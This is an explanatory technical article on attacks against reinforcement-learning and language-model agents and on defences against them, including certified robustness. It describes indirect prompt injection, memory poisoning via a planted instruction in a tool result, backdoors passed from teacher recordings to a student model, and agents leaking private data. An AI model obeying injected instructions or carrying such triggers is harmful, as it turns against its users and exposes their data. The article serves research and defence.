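Some agents learn in deployment even though their parameters are frozen. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between option A, which gives a reward of 1, and option B, which gives 0.6. It records past rewards and picks the option with the higher average. After ten true rewards from A, an attacker makes A's reward appear to be 0. Seven false rewards lower A's average to 10/17, or about 0.59, and the agent switches to B. Even if the attack then stops, the agent no longer tries A, so it never observes A's true reward again. The harm continues until someone clears the record, although no parameter has changed.

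A transformer can do something similar with the record in its context, the data it takes in before each decision. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* tests the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which is trained on many tasks to predict the best action from a record of past actions and rewards. In a new task its weights stay fixed, and it improves only because the record grows.

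In the main experiment, the agent made 500 choices among five options whose average rewards were between 0 and 1. The attacker could falsify the reward for 40% of the choices. The table gives the regret, or missed reward, which would be about 167 for an agent that chose at random.

| Learner | No attack | Random false rewards | Attack trained on this learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT, weights frozen | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
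| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |

Thompson sampling and UCB are standard online methods that keep a running estimate for each option. The attack harmed both these methods and the frozen transformer by corrupting the information they use to infer the best option. Whether that information is stored in a table of estimates or in a network's context makes little difference to the attacker.

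Whether this attack counts as evasion depends on what counts as the policy. If the policy is the whole rule from a history to an action, the attack is evasion with the reward as one of the inputs, because the attacker has only fed the rule a false history and hasn't changed it. If the policy is the behaviour the agent has settled on in the current task, the attacker has taught it a worse one. The simplest way to avoid the ambiguity is probably to state which store of information the attack corrupts and how long the corruption lasts.

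Backdoors can also exploit a policy's memory. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea mention an earlier attack on recurrent policies, which carry an internal memory from step to step. The attack's effect continues after the trigger has disappeared from the observation.

### Hostile text as an observation

Agents built on language models face these attacks in everyday use. Developers commonly tune such models with reinforcement learning, among other methods, and freeze the weights before release. The agent's observation is everything in its context, including the user's request, web pages it has opened and results from software tools. Its actions are its replies and tool calls.

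In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. The model cannot reliably separate text it should obey from text it should only use as information, so it sometimes follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. This resembles an observation attack because the weights stay the same and the attacker controls part of the input. It is closest to the printed patch in front of a robot arm, since the page actually contains the words and the agent reads them correctly. The natural limit on the attack is which parts of the input an outsider can write, since a pixel budget does not apply to text.

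*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

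Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers would rarely know this much. But the rates are averages over every attempt, including early and unskilled ones, and a determined attacker needs to succeed only once. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning.

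An attack that usually fails on the first attempt can often succeed when repeated. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, that chance was 57.1%.

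If those attempts had been independent, an attacker would have been more than 99% likely to succeed within 25 tries. The slower rise suggests that attacks succeed within a few tries in some situations and fail in others however often they are repeated. A single average for a model therefore doesn't show how much its vulnerability varies between situations.

Newer models have improved. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. Repeating it matters because attackers develop new injections, and a model that resists last year's may still be vulnerable to the new ones.

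None of these measurements isolates reinforcement learning. They apply to complete products, whose behaviour also reflects pretraining, imitation and the software around the model.

### From a web page to memory, and from memory to the weights

Suppose an email falsely states that the user wants all outgoing invoices copied to a certain address. An agent without lasting memory may leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the statement as a preference may leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test of how far such text spreads.

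They added a hostile instruction to one tool result in an agent's first task and then gave the agent ordinary tasks, each in a fresh context, so the instruction could reach later tasks only through memory. The attack worked only if the memory system stored the instruction and later retrieved it, and the agent then acted on it. The table shows how often each step occurred with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and five memory systems, after an automated search had improved the wording of the instruction.

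| Memory system | Stored the instruction | Retrieved it in later tasks | Agent obeyed in later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% |

Graphiti always stored the instruction but often failed to retrieve it, because it returns short facts about relationships rather than the full record of a session. An agent that obeyed the instruction might also save a record of doing so, which a later search could return along with the original.

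These agents started with empty memories, which helped the attacker. In harder trials, Yang and colleagues mixed four kinds of task and first filled the memory with around 50 ordinary conversations. The agent then obeyed the attacker in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none when it used Letta.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports similar attacks on deployed assistants. The attacks planted the intended false memory in 24 of 25 trials with ChatGPT-5.4, 24 of 25 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 of 25 with Kimi K2.6. Exploiting it was much harder. In separate tests of complete attacks meant to trigger an action, success rates ranged from 3% to 66% when the later request was close to the subject of the false memory, and from 0% to 5% when it wasn't.

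Researchers call this memory poisoning, although the model's parameters don't change. The name is reasonable because the attacker corrupts something the agent will rely on later and doesn't have to be present when the harm occurs. But the fault is in the stored record, so deleting every copy of it restores the agent without retraining.

The hostile text becomes poisoning in the strict sense once a developer trains on its effects. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied a common way of producing training data, in which a strong "teacher" model performs tasks and a smaller "student" learns to imitate the recordings. They placed injections in the tools and web pages that the teacher used. Some of the recordings then showed the teacher obeying the injections and leaking private data, and these went into the student's training set, which the attacker never touched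 directly.

Before this training, the injection made the student leak data in 17% of tasks on a tool-use benchmark and 41% on a web-browsing benchmark. Afterwards, the figures were 100% and 92%, although only 5% and 2.3% of the training examples were poisoned. The training had turned an existing weakness into an almost reliable trigger, so it's not always possible to clearly separate weaknesses that attackers find from those they plant.

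Training also made the student more competent. It completed under 1% of tasks on the browsing benchmark before training and 16% after, so part of the increase may come from a greater ability to carry out any instruction, including a hostile one. A student trained on clean recordings would be a fairer comparison.

In a related experiment, Boisvert and colleagues took a student that had acquired a backdoor from directly poisoned data and trained it further with reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks. Its success rate rose from 35% to 45%, but the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time. The trigger never appeared during this training, and the reward depended only on completing the task, so the student never received a lower reward for leaking data.

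## Defences and what they guarantee

A policy is robust to evasion if it still earns a high return under the strongest attack that the budget allows. Surviving the attacks that someone happened to try is a weaker property. For a large neural network, nobody can calculate the worst-case return exactly, but it lies between two numbers:

proved lower bound ≤ worst-case return ≤ lowest return under any attack tried

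Testing can show that a policy is fragile but cannot prove that it is robust, because a new attack may lower the return below the worst found so far. Guaranteeing a minimum return under attack requires a proof, known as a certificate. Most defences come without one. Their developers try to raise the worst-case return and use attacks to estimate how much they have raised it.

### Penalising sensitivity

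One defence is to train a policy that acts almost identically on similar observations. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* justifies this with the theorem that also supports its MAD attack. The strongest attack reduces the policy's value by at most D times a constant that depends only on the discount factor and the largest reward. D is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities when it observes the true state and when it observes anything the attacker may show in that state. This distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no action in common.

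SA-PPO, the paper's version of PPO, adds a penalty based on this distance. For each state the agent visits, the algorithm looks for the permitted observation that changes the action probabilities most, then adjusts the weights to shrink that change. If the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution, the penalty is half the quantity that the MAD attack maximises.

Under the most damaging of five attacks, an ordinary PPO policy's score on Humanoid fell from 5,271 to 884. An SA-PPO policy's score fell only from 6,624 to 6,074, so the penalty improved normal performance as well. It helped less on Hopper, where the score fell from 3,523 to 1,403 with SA-PPO and from 3,168 to 734 with PPO. A simpler defence used the critic attack to perturb observations in half of the training steps. Its policies scored at most 234 on any of the three simulated bodies, even without an attack.

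The theorem itself guarantees almost nothing at typical settings. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant in its bound is 19,802. If an attacker can shift the action probabilities by only 0.01, the bound allows a loss of about 198. But values in such a task lie between −100 and 100, so no attack could cause a loss of more than 200 anyway.

The bound is weak because it has to cover environments in which a single mistake is final. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step on a narrow path, and −1 per step forever once it steps off. Without an attack, its value is 100. If an attack makes it step off with probability 0.01 at each step, its value drops to about −0.5, a loss of 100.5. So no bound based only on the discount factor, the reward size and the shift in probabilities could be twice as tight. A much tighter bound would have to use facts about the environment, such as how easily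 the agent can recover.

The theorem uses the largest shift over all states, while SA-PPO's penalty adds up the shifts in states the agent visited, so the penalty doesn't control the quantity in the theorem either. The case for SA-PPO therefore rests on its experimental results.

### Training against a learned attacker

Penalising sensitivity doesn't help if the right action differs between similar observations. In the small grid with traps, an agent that acted identically in neighbouring squares would struggle to avoid the traps. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that an agent facing a fixed attacker is in a partially observable MDP, where remembering past observations helps. For the grid, they calculated a policy with eight memory states that almost cancelled the effect of one particular attacker.

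Their method for larger problems is alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). It first holds the policy fixed while an SA-RL attacker learns to exploit it, then holds the attacker fixed while the policy learns to resist it, and repeats. The most robust version also gives the policy a memory and adds a penalty like SA-PPO's. Sun and colleagues replaced the SA-RL attacker with their own PA-AD and called the result PA-ATLA.

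The table shows average returns on Ant, with the same perturbation budget throughout.

| Training method | No attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | 4,292 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| ATLA | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested ATLA thoroughly by the standards of the time, using six types of attack with hundreds of separately trained adversaries. The most damaging of these left the Ant policy with a return of 3,765 points. PA-AD, a stronger attack, later cut the same policy's return to 220. The 3,765 was therefore only an upper limit on the policy's worst-case return, and the 2,986 for PA-ATLA is also an upper limit.

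A defence can also look stronger than it is when evaluators test it only with the attack used to train it. On Hopper, PA-ATLA, which trains against PA-AD, had a return of 2,521 under that attack but only 1,529 under SA-RL, which is usually weaker. Evaluators should therefore use several different kinds of attack, adapt each to the defence, and report the lowest return.

### Normal performance and worst-case performance

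Robust training often makes a policy perform worse when it is not under attack. *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary PPO with training that maximises the return under the strongest attacker the algorithm can find. Each cell gives the return without an attack, followed by the return under the most damaging of six attacks.

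| Robot | PPO | Worst-case training | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

On Ant, worst-case training produced a policy that lost almost nothing under attack but earned less than a third of PPO's normal return.

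In theory, the two goals needn't conflict. If no permitted observation changes which action is best, some policy is optimal both with and without an attacker. The grid with traps doesn't meet this condition, because a one-square error can change the best move. Li, Lv and colleagues argue that the difficulty is in finding such a policy, because a strong attacker sharply lowers the return of every fragile policy, including those that training must pass through to reach a better one. Training then stops at a policy that is robust but mediocre. In one small example, training from about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor solution.

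Their remedy, BARPO, uses a milder attacker that maximises the change in the policy's action probabilities, much as MAD does, and mixes in ordinary training. On Ant, the BARPO policy earned a higher return under attack than the worst-case-trained policy earned without one. BARPO kept a smaller share of its return under attack, 56% compared with 96%, but that measure favours policies whose return is low even without an attack.

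The paper's results for SA-PPO also show that comparing defences across studies is risky. Li, Lv and colleagues trained 17 agents with each method and reported the median. Their SA-PPO policy scored 2,355 points on Ant under PA-AD, while Sun and colleagues' scored −1,296 with the same budget. The victims or the attackers must have differed considerably in quality.

### A shared benchmark

A shared benchmark removes some of these differences. *RoAd-RL* tests six trained agents under FGSM, PGD, JSMA or no attack, with various defences that process the observation before it reaches the policy. Its score is the average return over attack budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by the agent's normal return, so a score of 1 means no loss.

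One of the agents learned Lunar Lander with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions. PGD lowered its score to 0.59, and averaging the last three observations raised it to 0.75. Other defences did more harm than the attacks. FGSM lowered a DQN's score on the same game to 0.79, but the score was −2.02 with a detector that replaces suspicious observations.

On a motorway task, a SAC agent under FGSM scored 1.00 with no defence and 0.54 with averaging over time, so the results don't support the developers' description of averaging as consistently strong. Averaging makes the agent react to slightly outdated information, which could do more harm at motorway speeds than a small perturbation does.

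*RoAd-RL* includes no attacks that plan ahead, and it computes its gradient attacks on the policy without the defence in front of it. Its scores therefore show how well defences work against an unprepared attacker. The developers plan to add adversarial training and certificates.

### Certifying actions

A certificate is a calculated guarantee that holds for every permitted attack. The simplest type guarantees that a single action will not change. For example, the four-pixel policy used earlier to illustrate FGSM chooses action A because g = −0.3. Changing each pixel by up to ε moves g by at most (3 + 1 + 2 + 4)ε = 10ε, so if ε is below 0.03, g stays negative and no attack can change the action.

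For a deep network, the calculation has to be approximate. It follows the range of possible values through the network layer by layer, widening the range wherever it can't track the values exactly. The final range includes every output an attacker could produce, but may also include many that no attacker could, so a policy can be safe even when the calculation can't prove it. One version of SA-DQN kept its perfect Pong score of 21 under a ten-step PGD attack, yet the 2020 paper's method could not certify any of its actions.

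Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, describe CARRL, which uses such ranges to choose actions. For each action, CARRL calculates a lower bound on the Q-value over all states close to the observation, then takes the action with the highest lower bound. But Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, object that this guarantees only the network's estimate, not the true reward. If a network in the toy MDP wrongly values BAD at 9 in and around state T, CARRL's lower bound for BAD will also be 9, and the agent will still lose 20 points.

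If no attack can change any action in an episode, then no attack can change the return. But this argument fails if even one action is uncertified, even an action taken in Pong while the ball is far from the paddle.

### Certifying the return

Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by certifying the total return directly. Their agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before acting on it. The noise partly hides the attacker's perturbations, so episodes with and without an attack become statistically similar. The attacker can choose each perturbation $\delta_t$ in the light of everything that has happened so far, but has a single budget B for the whole episode:

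$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le B$

Suppose that, without an attack, the noisy policy reaches a certain return with probability p. Under any attack within the budget, it still does so with probability at least

$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\right)$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If p is 0.9, the guaranteed probability is 78% for B = σ/2, 61% for B = σ and 24% for B = 2σ.

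The proof has to account for an attacker who adapts. The noise at one step affects what the agent does and therefore what the attacker does later, so the attacked observations don't follow a simple shifted normal distribution. Kumar and colleagues prove that the worst case is no worse than if the attacker used the whole budget, B, on one number in the first observation, which reduces the problem to comparing two normal distributions whose means are B apart. They also construct a task and policy for which the guarantee is exact, so a stronger guarantee would have to use more information about the task.

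These probabilities also give a bound on the average return. As *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) explains, the evaluator runs the noisy policy many times, bounds the probability of reaching each level of return, and integrates over the levels. In Pong and the cart-and-pole task, Kumar and colleagues' guaranteed average return was higher than what undefended agents achieved under a practical attack.

The certificate has two main drawbacks. More noise allows a larger certified budget but makes the observations less informative, so the agent performs worse even without an attack. The evaluator also has to estimate p from a limited number of episodes. If all 1,000 noisy episodes reach the target return, we can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.997. Even then, the guaranteed probability of reaching the target under attack falls below one half once B exceeds about 2.75σ.

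The budget is also small compared with those of common attacks. Changing all 28,224 inputs of an Atari policy by 1/255 gives a perturbation of length 0.66 in one observation, or about 21 over 1,000 steps. Based on those 1,000 episodes, guaranteeing even a 50% chance of reaching the target under this attack would require σ above 7, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

Other certificates use different budgets or guarantee different things. *CROP* (2021) limits the perturbation at each step to ε, which allows a total perturbation length of up to ε√H over H steps. It bounds the average return and chosen percentiles of the return. It also gives an absolute bound by certifying individual states and searching through the action changes an attacker could still cause. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers perturbations to actions as well as to observations.

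An average can hide occasional disasters, so Li, Panda and Xiang certify a risk-averse measure of the return G instead:

$\dfrac{1}{\beta}\log E\left[e^{\beta G}\right], \quad \beta < 0$

For example, a policy that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability averages 5, but with β = −0.1 it scores 3.8. Li, Panda and Xiang found that training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified bounds, especially for large budgets. Too much risk aversion lowered the bounds again because the policies became overcautious.

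All these guarantees apply only to perturbations within the stated budget. They don't cover an opponent that lies down in a strange position, or a floor more slippery than the one in the evaluator's simulator.

### Learning from corrupted experience

A defence against poisoning has to limit how far false data can change what the agent learns. One approach is to replace averages with statistics that a few false values can't move much, such as medians. In the earlier example of an agent choosing between two options, seven false zeros after ten true rewards of 1 made it abandon option A for B, which paid 0.6. An agent that compared medians would still value A at 1, and the attacker would need ten false zeros to make it switch.

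A learner that ignores rare large rewards because they might be false will also ignore genuine ones. For example, an option that gives a reward of 100 once in 50 tries and otherwise nothing is worth 2 on average, but its median reward is 0.

Medians also fail if most of the rewards for one action are false, and an attacker can concentrate on a single action. In the toy MDP, an agent that had settled on STOP tried BAD in about one episode out of 600. An attacker who falsifies the reward each time corrupts less than 0.2% of the episodes but all of the evidence about BAD. Limiting the overall share of false rewards is therefore not enough. Zhang, Ma and colleagues' guarantee for Q-learning depends instead on a limit on the size of each change, but it covers only very small changes.

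A developer who trains on a stored dataset can obtain a guarantee by having several policies vote. Suppose they divide the data into 50 parts and train a separate policy on each. In some state, 40 of the policies choose STOP and 10 choose ON. Changing one record affects only one part, and so at most one vote. An attacker who changes 14 records can reduce the majority to 26 against 24 but can't overturn it. This defence is again weak in rare situations. If only two parts contain any experience of state T, most of the votes there come from policies that have learned nothing about it.

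### Catching backdoors at run time

Two defences from 2026 work even if the developer has neither the policy's training data nor its weights.

*Plan2Cleanse* looks for triggers by planning. Before deployment, the defender controls the opponent in a simulator and searches for sequences of moves that make the policy lose reward, focusing on variations of moves that have already lowered its reward. In deployment, whenever the opponent makes a move close to a known trigger, the program simulates several alternatives to the policy's chosen action and carries out the best one.

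The researchers tested this on two-player races between simulated robots. The search found a working trigger in 99.7% of runs with humanoids and 94.6% with four-legged robots. PolicyCleanse, an earlier method that trains a policy to find triggers, succeeded in about 60% of runs with either robot. Rarely activated backdoors were harder to find, and in a simulated mobile network the detection rate for the least responsive type was 73.5%.

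Replanning raised the humanoid's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%. A humanoid without a backdoor won only 47.0% of the time, so some of the improvement probably came from planning ahead, which would help even a policy without a backdoor. With the four-legged robots, *Plan2Cleanse* reached 31.3%, while PolicyCleanse, which retrains the policy, reached 40.3%. Each intervention in these races takes about 2,000 simulated steps, so the defender needs a fast and fairly accurate simulator.

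The search for a trigger is essentially an evasion attack, since it looks for legal moves that make a frozen policy fail. As with other attacks used for testing, finding no trigger doesn't prove that none exists.

In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) detect unusual behaviour instead of the trigger. They record 20,000 episodes in a clean environment and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The uncertainty is high for states and actions unlike those in the recordings, so PolicyGuard flags steps with high uncertainty during deployment. The model works on whole episodes, so PolicyGuard completes the current one with endings from recorded episodes and averages the results.

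Guo and Huang measure detection by the probability that a detector scores a step affected by a backdoor higher than a normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. In seven games, the detector PolicyGuard averaged 0.856 for image triggers and 0.859 for triggers in an opponent's behaviour. STRIP, an older detector, did better on image triggers, at 0.900. But its score fell to 0.482 when the attacker hard-coded the backdoor as a separate policy that takes over at the trigger, while PolicyGuard scored 0.868.

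These figures can still mean many false alarms. In a test on Pong with a newer backdoor attack, PolicyGuard caught 75% of the affected steps and flagged 10% of the normal ones. If 10 steps out of 1,000 were affected, it would raise seven or eight correct alarms and about 100 false ones, too many for an operator to stop the system at every alarm.

Guo and Huang also tested attackers who knew about the detector and taught the policy harmful actions that looked almost normal. In two games, these backdoors worked only when the attacker poisoned more than 40% of the data, and the policy's normal performance then dropped. This is encouraging, but the defence's inventors designed the attack, and ATLA also looked strong until other researchers attacked it.

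### Why a guarantee for one attack doesn't cover the other

A certificate against evasion takes the trained policy as given. Suppose poisoning has produced a policy for the toy MDP that chooses ON in every observation of S and BAD in every observation of T. No perturbation that leaves the two states distinguishable can change its actions, so an evaluator could certify every action as robust even though the policy's guaranteed return is only −18. A certificate for the return would reveal this low value, but only if the evaluator used the true rewards.

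The vote among 50 policies, by contrast, guarantees that an attacker who changes 14 training records can't alter the chosen action for a given observation, but it doesn't limit the effect of altering the observation itself. The 50 policies learned the same task from similar data, so a perturbation that fools one of them may well fool most of the others.

The two kinds of guarantee overlap for backdoors with small triggers. A return certificate covers every perturbation within its budget, including a trigger, however the attacker planted it. But a 3 × 3 patch that turns nine pixels from black to white has a Euclidean length of 3 in a single frame, and 30 if it stays on screen for 100 frames. With noise of σ = 1, which would already obscure pixel values between 0 and 1, a certificate based on 1,000 episodes couldn't guarantee even a 50% chance of reaching the target if the patch appeared in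 just one frame.
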